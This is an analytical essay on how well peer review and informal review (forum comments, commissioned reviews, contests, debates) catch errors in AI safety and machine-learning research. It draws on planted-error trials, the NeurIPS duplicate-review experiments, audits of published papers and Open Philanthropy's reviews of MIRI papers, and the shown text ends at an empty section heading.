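# Do Informal Reviews Catch Errors in AI Safety Research? The Evidence and How to Measure It

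## What it means to catch an error, and who claims to do it

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. AI alignment is the part concerned with making systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Much of the field developed online. Researchers post papers to preprint servers, publish technical reports on their employers' websites, and write up proofs and experiments on LessWrong, a discussion site, or on the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site with an invited membership. Some of this work later goes to a conference or journal. Much of it never does, and any checking it gets comes from people no editor appointed.

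In most sciences the standard check is peer review, in which a conference or journal picks experts to read a submission and uses their reports to help decide whether to publish it. Informal review is any checking outside that process. In AI safety it takes four main forms: comments, commissioned reviews (where a funder, author or laboratory asks an expert for an opinion), contests and bounties, and debates.

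| Mechanism | Who reads | When | Reward | What happens to a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refereeing | A few experts whom editors or organisers choose | Before publication | Usually none | Goes to author and editor, who can refuse the paper |
| Comments | Anyone who cares to | Any time after posting | Votes and reputation | Stands in public under the post; the author may ignore it |
| Commissioned review | A named or anonymous expert | Before or after release | Often a fee | Goes to whoever asked for it, who may publish it |
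| Contests and bounties | Anyone who wants the prize | While the offer stands | Money for accepted entries | Judges rule on it |
| Debates | An opponent, before an audience or judge | Usually after publication | Winning the argument | The audience weighs it; nobody has a duty to correct anything |

### What counts as an error

An error is a statement, proof step, calculation, piece of code or inference that is wrong by the work's own standards. A reviewer has to do different things to find each kind.

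Some errors are gaps in proofs. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (johnswentworth and Lorell, 2025) presented a theorem about two observed variables, either of which alone holds nearly all the information that both carry about a hidden third. According to the theorem, this redundancy approximately survives when one resamples the hidden variable. The proof scaled most of the probabilities down towards zero, then replaced the measure of error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with the second-order term of its series expansion. That replacement is safe only if the later terms shrink faster than the one kept. The later terms depend on the ratio δ/√P, where P and Q are the two probability distributions being compared and δ = √P − √Q. The scaling shrinks δ and √P at the same rate, so the ratio stays constant and the dropped terms never become negligible. Two readers, Jeremy Gillen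 and Alfred Harwood, pointed this out and gave a counterexample in which the resulting error was over ten times the larger of the two starting errors. Lorell (2025) conceded that they "showed us that we were wrong" and offered a new proof with a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Code can have a bug even when the proof it accompanies is correct. In the same exchange, a participant noticed that SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, sometimes lost numerical precision without warning, and that this had caused sizeable errors in a few results.

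An error in how results were calculated often shows up as wrong numbers. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, rates each system by its time horizon, the length of task at which the system has a 50 percent chance of success. It estimates the horizon by fitting a curve with two parameters, the horizon itself and a slope. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the fit mistakenly included a penalty term until 3 March 2026, so the estimates were not the best-fitting values. The fix lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20 percent. A referee who had only the paper could at most have noticed that the numbers were odd, because finding the cause required looking at the fitting procedure.

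People can rely too heavily on correct numbers. On METR's chart, the leading systems' progress in 2025 fell between time horizons of one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot* uses METR's own published task data to show that only 14 tasks had estimated lengths in that range. All 14 results may be right, but the paper argues that they are too few to settle questions about AI timelines or how American and Chinese progress compare. This criticism applies partly to METR's readers.

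Last, a study may lack a control, a comparison that would rule out another explanation or show where a result stops holding. MINT Lab's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a possible case. Adam Karvonen, Samuel Marks and nine co-authors trained "activation oracles", language models that answer questions about another model's internal activations. On a test of recovering secret words, the oracles scored 21 percent, against 4 percent for the best competing method. Every oracle in that paper had a clean version of its model to train on. Raffaello Fornasiere and four colleagues tried oracles without a safe base model and reported that they did significantly worse. The missing test is an error in the original paper only if that paper claimed to cover this condition.

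Many objections to research fit none of these kinds. A critic may accept every line of a proof but think the theorem useless, or accept an experiment but dislike its framing. Such disagreements can matter more than an algebra mistake, but a count of errors has to leave them out because they are not errors. This distinction came up in the thread under *Review AI Alignment posts*, a call for people to assess alignment posts from 2021 in LessWrong's yearly retrospective, the LessWrong Review. One commenter proposed splitting each review into sections on the work's importance and its details, and added that forum discussion had a lot about importance and little about details compared with academic refereeing.

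### Four links

For a review to remove an error, four things have to happen in order:

P(caught) = P(read closely) × P(noticed, if read) × P(reported, if noticed) × P(acted on, if reported)

Multiplying four links at 80 percent each gives 41 percent. If one link falls to 10 percent and the others stay at 80, the product drops to 5 percent. Even if the other three were perfect, it could not exceed 10 percent.

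The resampling theorem went through all four links in public. Gillen read the post early on and commented that its first part, the scaling step, "feels like magic" and made him suspicious, while everything else made sense to him. He had read it closely and suspected roughly the right part, but had not yet noticed the flaw. About eight weeks after publication, he and Harwood, who were working through the proof as a project, had a numerical counterexample. One of them spent a full day looking for a fault in his own code before believing it. The theorem's authors had seen similar counterexamples but attributed them to numerical error, so the people who knew the proof best had failed at the second link. After Gillen posted the finding, they set aside a day to check it. They first replied that the flaw was not obviously fatal, but before long they put the chance that it invalidated a large part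 of their theory at over 80 percent.

Supporters of each mechanism focus on a different step in catching an error. Refereeing should be strong at the first and last steps, because the referee has agreed to read the paper and the editor can refuse it until the author fixes it. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher who defends refereeing, argues that forum comments are weak at the last step because commenters cannot block publication. He says that if an author and a commenter are still arguing six replies down, the post stands and nobody reads the argument.

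Comments could catch errors because many readers each have a chance to notice them. If n people read closely, and each independently has a chance q of spotting a given flaw, then the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^n. In a hypothetical example, twenty casual experts who each have a 10 percent chance would catch the flaw 88 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for three referees at 40 percent each. This calculation is too favorable to forums for two reasons. Readers with the same training tend to miss the same things, so their chances are not independent. A post also may not get twenty close readers, or even one. Three years after it launched, the Alignment Forum had about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or four to five comments per post, and few comments are line-by-line checks.

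Commissioned reviews address the first link by asking a particular person to read the work. There is a small piece of evidence that asking works. A prizewinner in an AI alignment contest recalled emailing friends for feedback before submitting and getting it over 70 percent of the time. A public request after the win, in the top comment on the prize announcement, had produced three short comments. However, friends are more likely than strangers to respond, and giving feedback is not the same as finding errors. Choosing a reviewer who knows the technique should also help with noticing errors, since that person knows where it usually fails.

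Contests and bounties pay people to read and, above all, to report what they find. Reporting takes more work than it seems to. In the thread under *Review AI Alignment posts*, a prominent commenter whom the others address as Rohin said he gave authors feedback on their papers privately. Making it public would take perhaps ten times the work, he said, because he would have to write for strangers and to a higher standard. Prize money might compensate for some of that work, but it also rewards people for submitting weak claims in the hope that one will be accepted.

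Debates give an opponent a reason to look for a flaw and point it out, but they don't ensure that anyone acts on it. The same thread discussed the MIRI dialogues, long written arguments between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and their critics. One commenter there thought the dialogues had changed the minds of many readers but hardly any of the people arguing.

### Words for keeping score

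A mechanism's detection rate is the share of the errors present that it finds. An outsider can count only the errors that someone reported, so a measured rate covers the first three links together. A false alarm is a claimed error that turns out not to be an error. If a paper contains ten errors and its reviewers make six claims, four of them correct, the detection rate is 40 percent and there are two false alarms.

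It is hard to establish how many errors there were to catch. Doing so takes an answer key, an independent list of the errors present or of the right answers. Researchers can make one by planting errors, or approximate one through a later, more careful audit of the same work. Without a key, even a single claim can remain unresolved. Cohen, for example, had complained that the alignment community ignored his theorem about conditions under which an advanced agent would not aim to kill everyone. A commenter answered that the result assumed a human mentor with "access to the ground truth of the universe". Cohen replied that it assumed nothing about the mentor, who could be "a two-year-old or a corpse". The commenter noted the dispute and stood by the objection. Either the commenter had found an overstatement or this was a false alarm, and the votes under the comment do not settle which.

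How much credit a catch deserves depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have come to light, and when, if the work had gone through a different review mechanism or none. The researchers behind the resampling theorem already had counterexamples, which they blamed on the arithmetic. They might have found the flaw themselves within weeks, or they might have kept blaming the arithmetic and built more theory on the theorem.

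### What people say about forums and referees

The Alignment Forum's founders made the strongest claim for checking work online. When they launched the site in October 2018, they explained why they had not started a journal, as they might have done two decades earlier. They said a forum promised "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review", in a passage reproduced in an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. An earlier LessWrong post, *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review*, argued that online, every specialist can see all the unfiltered work in the field, any one of them can draw the others' attention to it, and commenters have a reason to be careful because their comments are public. These are better reasons to expect a forum to spot promising work than to expect anyone to check a long proof line by line.

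Some writers are also disappointed with journal review. A physicist with a few refereed papers, replying to *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, wrote that the only useful comment from a referee had pointed out a typo in an equation, and that the rest had been gatekeeping. Adam Mastroianni says in an essay that refereeing does not "catch bad research and prevent it from being published". Asimov Press' *A Defense of Peer Review* responds to that essay.

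Others describe errors caught by formal peer review. A commenter on the post praising online discussion said that two anonymous referees had found important flaws in one of his articles, and that they would probably have ignored it if he had only put it online. Another researcher on LessWrong mentioned rejecting a paper because it contained an invalid theorem.

Rohin's doubts are about forums in particular. He predicted, without much confidence, that reviews on the Alignment Forum would engage poorly with details, because comments there already "don't seem very good" at it and typical commenters know too little machine learning to judge a paper in the field. He had also said that reviewers would need to reason better than the authors they reviewed. When someone objected that reviewers need only make different mistakes, he agreed but still did not expect them to catch much.

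*An Alignment Journal*, which announces a planned journal for the field, calls peer review "a crucial public good". It describes the feedback on informally reviewed work as "extremely uneven and illegible", with deep expert review often missing for all but the most popular pieces. The founders have an interest in promoting their journal, as the Forum's founders had in promoting their forum. *The Problems With Calling Comments Post-Publication Peer-Review* (2012), published in The Scholarly Kitchen, recalls how the medical journal *Pediatrics* opened its articles to online letters in late 1998. The letters were more numerous and better than expected, and a grocery store clerk sent in a memorable statistical correction. The editor who wrote the piece had launched the scheme and marketed it as peer review, but later decided that it wasn't peer review. His view may deserve slightly more weight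 than the founders' claims because it went against his own project.

None of these claims comes with a measured detection rate. They rest on catches that people remember, and nobody counted the misses. The physicist would tell the same story about the typo however many other errors the referees missed. If it was the only error in those papers, the referees caught 100 percent of the errors. If nineteen others are still in print, they caught 5 percent.

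## How many errors refereeing catches

The most direct way to measure refereeing is to plant errors in a paper, send it to referees and count how many they report. Medical journals were doing this by the 1990s, and their trials are still the best evidence on human referees. The evidence from machine learning, the field closest to AI safety, is weaker. One of the field's big conferences has twice sent a sample of submissions to two separate committees, and several groups of researchers have rechecked papers that referees had already passed.

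### Planted errors

In 1998 Godlee et al. reported a trial at a general medical journal. They took a paper the journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers, 221 of whom returned a report. The average report commented on two of the eight. Martyn (2011), who co-authored the trial, gives a rough idea of the spread in *Peer review*, which retells the trial as an invented conversation between an editor and Socrates. In that account, a few reviewers found four or five of the errors, more found one or two, and quite a lot found none.

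Godlee et al. set out to test whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote the paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a difference to the number of weaknesses they found. The trial also gives some evidence that referees don't slack off when they know the exercise is artificial. One of the five groups got the paper in the journal's usual way, with no mention of a study, and there was no significant difference between any of the groups. Martyn recalls that a few reviewers felt tricked when they learned the truth and wrote angry letters.

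The same year, Baxt and colleagues published a similar test at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They sent 262 reviewers a manuscript with ten major and thirteen minor errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey that briefly covers the older trials, reports that 203 reviewers found about a third of the major errors and that 68 percent did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions, which is a basic check for a referee. Even so, only about 7 percent recommended accepting the paper.

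Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) ran the largest trial at the *BMJ* and reported it in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*. They chose three published reports of randomised trials on general questions of how to organise clinical work, which reviewers from any specialty could follow. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. Of 1,256 reviewers, 609 agreed to take part. Between 418 and 522 of them read each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) later used the same data in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* to examine what the reviewers had found.

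| Trial | Reviewers who reported | Errors planted | Average found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major | about 3 | about a third |
| Godlee et al. | 221 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 522 | 9 major | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 418 to 522 | 9 major | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 418 to 522 | 9 major | 3.0 | 33% |

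A single medical referee finds between a quarter and a third of the serious errors an editor has planted. The rates are surprisingly similar across the rows, given that different people made up the errors.

That is a poor rate for finding errors, but a referee can help the editor decide whether to publish a paper without finding most of them. A referee who spots three of nine serious errors and recommends rejection has still kept the paper out of the journal. Schroter and colleagues suspected that some of their reviewers stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject the paper. On the second paper, reviewers with no training found only 2.13 of the nine major errors on average, yet 76 percent of them recommended rejection. But this works only when a paper is very bad, and *BMJ* reviewers would not normally see anything as poor as these test papers. If a paper has only one serious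 error, and that error is about as hard to spot as the average planted one, seven referees in ten will miss it.

Unlike referees, forum commenters can't reject a post, so a reader who suspects a post is wrong but can't name the error contributes very little.

Some features of the *BMJ* trial could have raised or lowered the detection rates. The reviewers knew they were in a study and were not paid. Some looked up the papers and found the published originals, then either assumed the work was sound or guessed that someone had altered it and searched harder. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued, so the later averages come from a somewhat better group. The score also ignores false alarms, so a reviewer who objected to every sentence would have scored nine out of nine.

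The averages are for one reviewer, but an editor usually has two or three reports. If each referee detects 29 percent of errors, rather than the 40 percent in the earlier hypothetical example, three referees working independently would catch 64 percent. This assumes that all errors are equally hard to find. Suppose instead that 80 percent of referees spot each of three easy errors, and only 3 percent spot each of the other six. The average referee still finds 2.58 of the nine errors, but three referees together now find only about 3.5, or 39 percent, because the second and third mostly repeat the first. Some of this overlap surely occurs in practice. In all three *BMJ* papers, the error that reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60 percent of those who recommended rejection named it. Reviewers did worse on errors concerning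 the context of the study.

Training helped only a little. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a one-day workshop, a second received a training package to use at home, and a control group got nothing. On the second paper, two to three months later, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 major errors and the home-study group 3.14, compared with 2.13 for the control group. On the third, about six months after that, the averages were 3.18, 3.37 and 2.71, and the smaller gap was no longer statistically significant once Schroter and colleagues adjusted for the reviewers' starting level. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, which reviews ten trials, also reports a small gain in error detection, from 2.7 errors out of nine to 3.25. That estimate almost certainly comes from the same *BMJ* trial, because it rests on a single study of 418 reviewers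 whose averages match those for the trial's third paper.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind on human referees at a machine-learning conference. Researchers have planted errors in machine-learning papers to test AI reviewers, as in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), but they rely on older work for evidence about human reviewers. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark for finding errors in papers, cites earlier controlled studies as evidence that experts can miss major errors and still recommend acceptance. The AI conference AAAI came a little closer when it added machine-written reviews to its 2026 round and asked participants, among other things, whether a review had "accurately identified technical errors" (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). But the answers are opinions, and without a list of known errors to check them against, an author who thinks a referee was wrong may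 simply not have accepted the error yet.

So anyone estimating a detection rate for machine-learning referees has to extrapolate from medicine, and it isn't obvious whether to adjust the rate up or down. It may be lower because new proofs have no standard form, whereas clinical trial reports do, and experienced readers know where those reports tend to go wrong. But it could be higher because conferences try to find referees who know the technique in question, while the *BMJ* papers were on generic topics.

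### The same paper, two committees

Machine learning's best-known experiments on refereeing took place at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. In 2014 its programme chairs picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two committees review each one separately. They describe the results in Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9 percent. (The article's text has 25.0 percent, a slip that got past its authors too.)

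The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment at a conference more than five times the size. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0 percent. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed on 35.1 percent. Because most submissions are rejected, the disagreements affect a large share of the accepted papers. In both years, each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

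These results show that acceptance involves a lot of luck. They don't measure what share of errors referees catch, although people often cite them as evidence that refereeing doesn't work. If two committees both overlook a false theorem, they will agree to accept the paper, so even perfect agreement is compatible with catching no errors. Cortes and Lawrence similarly note that if both committees chose papers by the length of the reference list, their decisions would be consistent but wrong. A high rate of disagreement doesn't show that committees miss errors either, because two committees that find every error in a paper may still disagree about whether the remaining idea is interesting enough to publish.

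Much of the disagreement does seem to come from taste. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score from 2014 as the sum of three parts:

score = quality of the paper + leniency of the reviewer + this reviewer's own view of this paper

The first part is what a paper's reviewers have in common, and the third is what remains of each reviewer's score after removing that shared part and the reviewer's general leniency. In the fitted model these two parts had almost the same variance, 1.28 and 1.27, so about half of the variation in the adjusted scores was particular to one reviewer. Some of that half could come from finding errors, since a referee who alone notices a broken proof will give an unusually low score, but the model can't distinguish this from a low score by a referee who found the paper dull.

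The 2021 experiment provides limited evidence about actual errors. The chairs asked the senior reviewers on papers with split decisions to read what the other committee had written, and got feedback on 99 of the 203. Of the responses, 48 percent described a borderline paper with no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found a significant problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or a methodological flaw. Beygelzimer and colleagues don't count these cases, but they report that four papers accepted by one committee were ultimately rejected because of a fatal flaw, and that in two more cases the committees knew of a flaw but disagreed about whether it was fatal. If only one committee had reviewed each paper, as in the normal process, some of those four would probably have appeared at the conference.

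Reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other set flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Ethics concerns are judgement calls, so this isn't a detection rate for errors either, but it shows that two groups of experts reading the same papers may rarely raise the same problem.

If someone made the same comparison for errors, it could show roughly what share of them reviewers catch. Suppose one committee finds six errors in a batch of papers, the other finds five, and three are on both lists. The first committee has then found three of the second's five errors, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all the errors, the papers contain about ten. The method overstates the share that committees catch if both find the easy errors and miss the hard ones. Both sets of reviews are public for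 every duplicated paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2021, so the data for such a comparison exist. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulates how far two committees would have disagreed at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, in each year from 2017 to 2025. Its results are close to the NeurIPS figures, but they too concern acceptance rather than errors.

The 2021 review form may be more informative about errors than the acceptance figures. Reviewers had to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Those who chose 5 declared that they had "checked the math/other details carefully", while those who chose 3 or lower declared that they had not. Reviews with a confidence of 3 were a normal part of the decision, so a paper could in principle go through refereeing with all its reviewers stating that they had not checked the proofs. In terms of the four links, the conference could guarantee that somebody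 had agreed to read the paper, but not that they had read it closely.

### Audits of accepted papers

*The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (Shepperd, Guo and colleagues, 2019), an early audit in machine learning, examined 49 papers on software that predicts which parts of a program contain bugs. All the papers came from outlets with at least minimal peer review. The results of such a classifier can be reduced to counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. One can often calculate all four from a few published percentages, and if the figures contradict each other or the description of the data, the paper must contain an error.

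Sixteen papers had contradictions of this sort. Seven ran many significance tests without adjusting the threshold, which makes chance findings look real. One paper had both problems, so 22 of the 49 had at least one demonstrable error. Referees could have made the same checks with a calculator, although 29 percent of the individual results were reported with too little information to check. The sample was small and covered only one part of the field, and some of the errors may have been copying mistakes.

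In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a language model to look for errors, which let them cover 2,500 papers (1,600 from ICLR, 500 from NeurIPS and 400 from the journal TMLR). First, OpenAI's GPT-5 lists a paper's objective mistakes, such as an invalid step in a proof, a miscalculation or a table that contradicts the text. A second GPT-5 pass rechecks each item, removes apparent false alarms, and marks as "substantive" those that could change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. Bianchi and colleagues told the model to ignore novelty, writing quality and choices of experimental design, so a missing control, however damaging, would normally not be counted.

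The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2 percent of the papers. The average number of flagged mistakes per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS, and from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR. Slightly over half of the flagged mistakes were in mathematics.

To test how reliable these numbers were, the researchers randomly selected 60 papers from those with at least one potentially substantive flag and checked all 316 flags by hand. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2 percent. Many of the 53 false alarms had mundane causes. In one case, the PDF-to-text software had dropped a square root sign, and the checker flagged the resulting formula. The researchers who confirmed the flags had also built the checker, so an outside panel might have been stricter.

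Precision is the share of flags that are right, so it doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed. The checker's precision would be 83.2 percent whether the 60 papers contained 300 mistakes, of which it found 88 percent, or 2,630, of which it found 10 percent. To estimate how many it missed, Bianchi and colleagues had to plant errors, as the medical editors did. They made three copies of each of five of their own published papers, put six mistakes in each copy, and ran the checker on all fifteen. It found 60 percent of the 90 planted mistakes, doing best on mathematics (67 percent) and worst on wrong cross-references (54 percent).

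If the checker also caught 60 percent of the real mistakes, the 60 papers would have contained about 438, and it would have missed 175 of them. Removing the false alarms and adding the misses would raise the 2025 NeurIPS average from 5.9 mistakes per paper to about 8. This figure is very rough, because some of the planted mistakes were easy to catch, like a wrong citation or a typo in a formula, while the real mistakes had already escaped the notice of both authors and referees.

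Most of what the checker found was trivial. One ICLR paper gives the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table, which would annoy anyone trying to reproduce the work but doesn't affect any conclusion. The human reviewers classed 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes, about a third, as substantive. This share overstates how common serious mistakes are, because the sample included only papers with at least one potentially substantive flag. Across all the papers, the checker put such a flag on 24 percent of those from ICLR, 31 percent from NeurIPS and 36 percent from TMLR. The "substantive" label is also loose. The checker and the human reviewers both applied it to only 62 of the confirmed mistakes, and one of the examples is a paper that overstated the size of a dataset by a factor of 100.

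A few mistakes were much worse. An ICLR 2021 paper claimed to prove that a certain neural network for graphs always gives different outputs for different graphs, as long as its components map different inputs to different outputs. The checker flagged one step in the proof, and a human reviewer then showed that the theorem is false. In the counterexample, one graph has two unconnected nodes labelled 0 and 2, another has two unconnected nodes labelled 1 and 3, and the network's single layer swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. The network pools the labels from before and after the layer, so it pools 0, 1, 2 and 3 for both graphs and gives them the same output.

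Refereeing missed an invalid step that undermined three of the four main theoretical results in an ICLR 2020 paper on optimal control. The proof used the ratio of the probability densities of two policies, one that always picks a single definite action and one that spreads its choices evenly over a continuous range. The first policy puts all its probability on one point, so it has no such density and the ratio doesn't exist. This is the sort of error that people have in mind when they say that refereeing protects the literature.

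The rise over time is harder to interpret. NeurIPS only began to require appendices in the same file as the paper in 2024 and 2025, so the checker then had more text to check. But the count still rose when Bianchi and colleagues restricted it to the first ten pages. Referees may have become worse at catching mistakes, or hurried authors may have submitted more of them. The audit covered only the published versions, so it can't separate these explanations.

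Some errors can be found only by experiment, so no reviewer, human or machine, can catch them just by reading the paper. For example, a defence against adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier) may look sound but fail against a better attack. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked nine defences from that year's ICLR and broke six completely and one partially. In 2025, a larger group that included Carlini attacked twelve newer defences for language models, not all of them from published papers, and got through most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Referees with only a manuscript and a few hours per paper were unlikely to find these failures.

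### Errors that referees fixed first

All of these audits count only the mistakes that remain in published papers, so they miss any that a referee pointed out and the author corrected before publication. This is a large gap, since correcting papers is much of what referees are for. The checker flagged 5.9 mistakes in the average NeurIPS 2025 paper. If refereeing had already removed two, its detection rate would be about 25 percent, and if it had removed twenty, the rate would be about 77 percent. The planted-error trials don't fill the gap, because they ended when the reports came in and no author had to revise anything.

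Rejected papers are even harder to account for. In 2021, NeurIPS kept their reviews private unless the authors chose to release them, so many of the errors that referees caught in those papers never became public. Rejected papers may also be published elsewhere, as more than a third of those that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later were, in other good venues. Some may have been corrected first, while others may have been published with their errors intact after review by referees who didn't know about the first reviews.

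## Commissioned reviews: outside experts read three theory papers

A funder can commission its own reviews of research instead of waiting for a conference to referee it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, was deciding how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which mainly studied the mathematics of reliable reasoning in AI systems. MIRI worked outside mainstream academia, on problems that often fitted no single field, and Open Philanthropy found its research hard to assess. It asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and commissioned reviews of them.

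Seven computer science professors and one graduate student served as external reviewers. Four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) also took part, and two of them read each of the four results that existed as papers. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent another 100 hours or so trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare their impressions.

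Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine of the reviews, five by external reviewers and four by advisers. The reviews of an unfinished draft and of a confidential result stayed private, and one adviser did not give permission to publish, so these nine may not be typical.

The external reviewers filled in a form with questions about what the paper covered, who else worked on such questions, how hard the results would be for someone else to derive, how significant they were and how clearly the paper presented them. One question dealt directly with correctness, namely whether the paper had addressed its questions "in a logically defensible way based on reasonable premises". Another was about what the conclusions would add to existing knowledge "if correct". The form had no instruction to go through the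 proofs line by line. The advisers' form put even less weight on correctness, labelling significance for AI safety "most important" and comments on technical quality "optional".

| Paper | Reviewer | View of its correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Software that proves theorems about its own logic | External | Presumed that the authors had tested the software |
| | Two advisers | Both called themselves unqualified to judge the technical work |
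| Probabilities for mathematical statements | External 1 | Skipped the question, but wrote elsewhere that the theorems "seem correct" |
| | External 2 | Found the argument defensible |
| | Adviser | Did not comment on the proofs |
| Learning from delayed feedback | External 1 | Reported several gaps in the main proof |
| | External 2 | Doubted that every argument was rigorous |
| | Adviser | Called the technical quality reasonable |

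The reviewer who skipped the question about correctness also left four other questions blank. Only one of the nine reviews works through the steps of a proof, and that review reports problems. The lack of complaints about the first two papers in the table is therefore weak evidence that their proofs are right.

### The gaps in Lemma 7

That review covered *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016), a paper about predicting the results of computations that are too large to run. In it, a learner consults a list of forecasters and has to keep making predictions while the results take longer and longer to arrive. The paper defines a forecaster as Bayes-optimal if each of its predictions is the best possible given the observations so far and the results of its predictions all eventually arrive. The main theorem is about an algorithm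 called EvOp. If the list includes a forecaster that is Bayes-optimal on some sequence of predictions, EvOp's loss on each prediction in that sequence approaches that forecaster's loss.

EvOp compares forecasters in pairs. It tests each pair only on predictions where the two disagree noticeably, and waits for the result of one test before starting the next. A forecaster's score against a rival is its total loss on these tests minus the rival's, minus a small constant for each test, so lower is better. EvOp then copies the forecaster whose highest score against any rival is lowest, after adjusting for its place on the list.

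The proof has two main parts. Lemma 7 (Lemma 1 in the version now online) shows that the worst score of a Bayes-optimal forecaster never rises above some limit. Lemma 8 shows that the worst score rises without limit for any forecaster whose predictions keep differing from the Bayes-optimal ones by a fixed margin. EvOp must therefore end up copying forecasters whose predictions converge to the optimal ones.

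To prove Lemma 7, Garrabrant and colleagues had to show that a rival is unlikely to beat the optimal forecaster by much through luck. On test i, the optimal forecaster's loss exceeds the rival's by at most rᵢ − vᵢ. Here vᵢ is a positive number that grows with the disagreement between the two, and rᵢ represents luck, which is zero on average. For a fixed number of tests t and a fixed threshold M, the proof uses the bound

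P( (r₁ − v₁) + … + (rₜ − vₜ) ≥ M ) ≤ exp(−bM),

where b is a positive constant.

External reviewer 1 objected to how the proof met the conditions for this bound. One condition is that luck must average zero given Gᵢ, the information available at test i. The paper defined Gᵢ as the list of observations before test i if the series of tests reached it, and as the complete record of observations if the series had already ended. Because the length of the series is random, the reviewer worried that Gᵢ might reveal something about the length, and therefore about the outcomes.

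This kind of information can shift an average. Suppose someone flips a fair coin until it lands tails. Anyone who learns that there was a sixth flip knows the fifth was heads, so for them the fifth flip no longer has even odds. But learning that there was a sixth flip doesn't change the odds for the sixth flip itself. The same reasoning answers the reviewer's worry, at least for the definitions in the version now online. Whether EvOp runs test i depends only on earlier observations, so anyone who has those observations already knows that the series reached test i, and luck on that test still averages zero. The original proof didn't explain this.

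More seriously, the proof used a random quantity in a bound that holds only for fixed ones. The threshold M included the number of tests completed by time n, which depends on the observations. The reviewer illustrated the error with an extreme case. If M is set equal to the sum on the left of the inequality, the sum is certain to be at least M, yet the bound gives a probability below one.

The reviewer also suggested a repair, which is to apply the bound separately for each fixed t. If the score ever exceeds a level Λ, it must do so after some number of tests, so the chance that this ever happens is at most the sum of the chances for each t. Writing c for the small constant that EvOp subtracts per test, the sum is

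exp(−bΛ) + exp(−b(Λ + c)) + exp(−b(Λ + 2c)) + … = exp(−bΛ) / (1 − exp(−bc)).

This is finite because c is positive, and it goes to zero as Λ grows, as the lemma requires. The version now online uses a sum of this kind.

The reviewer's third objection was that the paper assumed without proof that its random variables form a Markov chain, meaning that the past affects the next variable only through the present one. This is easy to show, because each variable is a complete list of observations up to some moment, so the latest one contains all the earlier ones and knowing them separately adds nothing. The reviewer wasn't sure the proof needed this property, because standard results about fair games might be enough. The reviewer also said that the proof of Lemma 8 used the same definitions and had the same problems.

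Soares, who co-wrote the paper and was MIRI's executive director, agreed in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that the proof was "a bit lax". He reported that Jessica Taylor, another co-author, had confirmed in an erratum that the variables depended only on the earlier observations and did form a Markov chain. He added that MIRI had updated the online paper.

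The reviewer had written that the validity of the results could not be established, though the proof could probably be fixed "with considerable effort". That seems too pessimistic, since the repairs take a few lines each. But "a bit lax" somewhat understates the problem, because putting a random number into a bound for fixed numbers is a wrong step, even when the lemma is true. I therefore count it as an error, but a much less damaging one than the flaw in the resampling theorem, which had a counterexample.

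The authors also seem not to have known about the error. Before the reviews arrived, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict them. Soares gave a 57 percent chance that the external reviewers would find this paper "meh", 35 percent that they would find it bad and 8 percent that they would find it good. He said he would be "quite surprised" if anyone found the result incorrect, apart from typos. The paper had been online since April 2016, and MIRI corrected it only after a funder had it reviewed. Someone else might have spotted the gaps later, but the authors don't appear to have been looking for them.

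### Doubts that may have been mistaken

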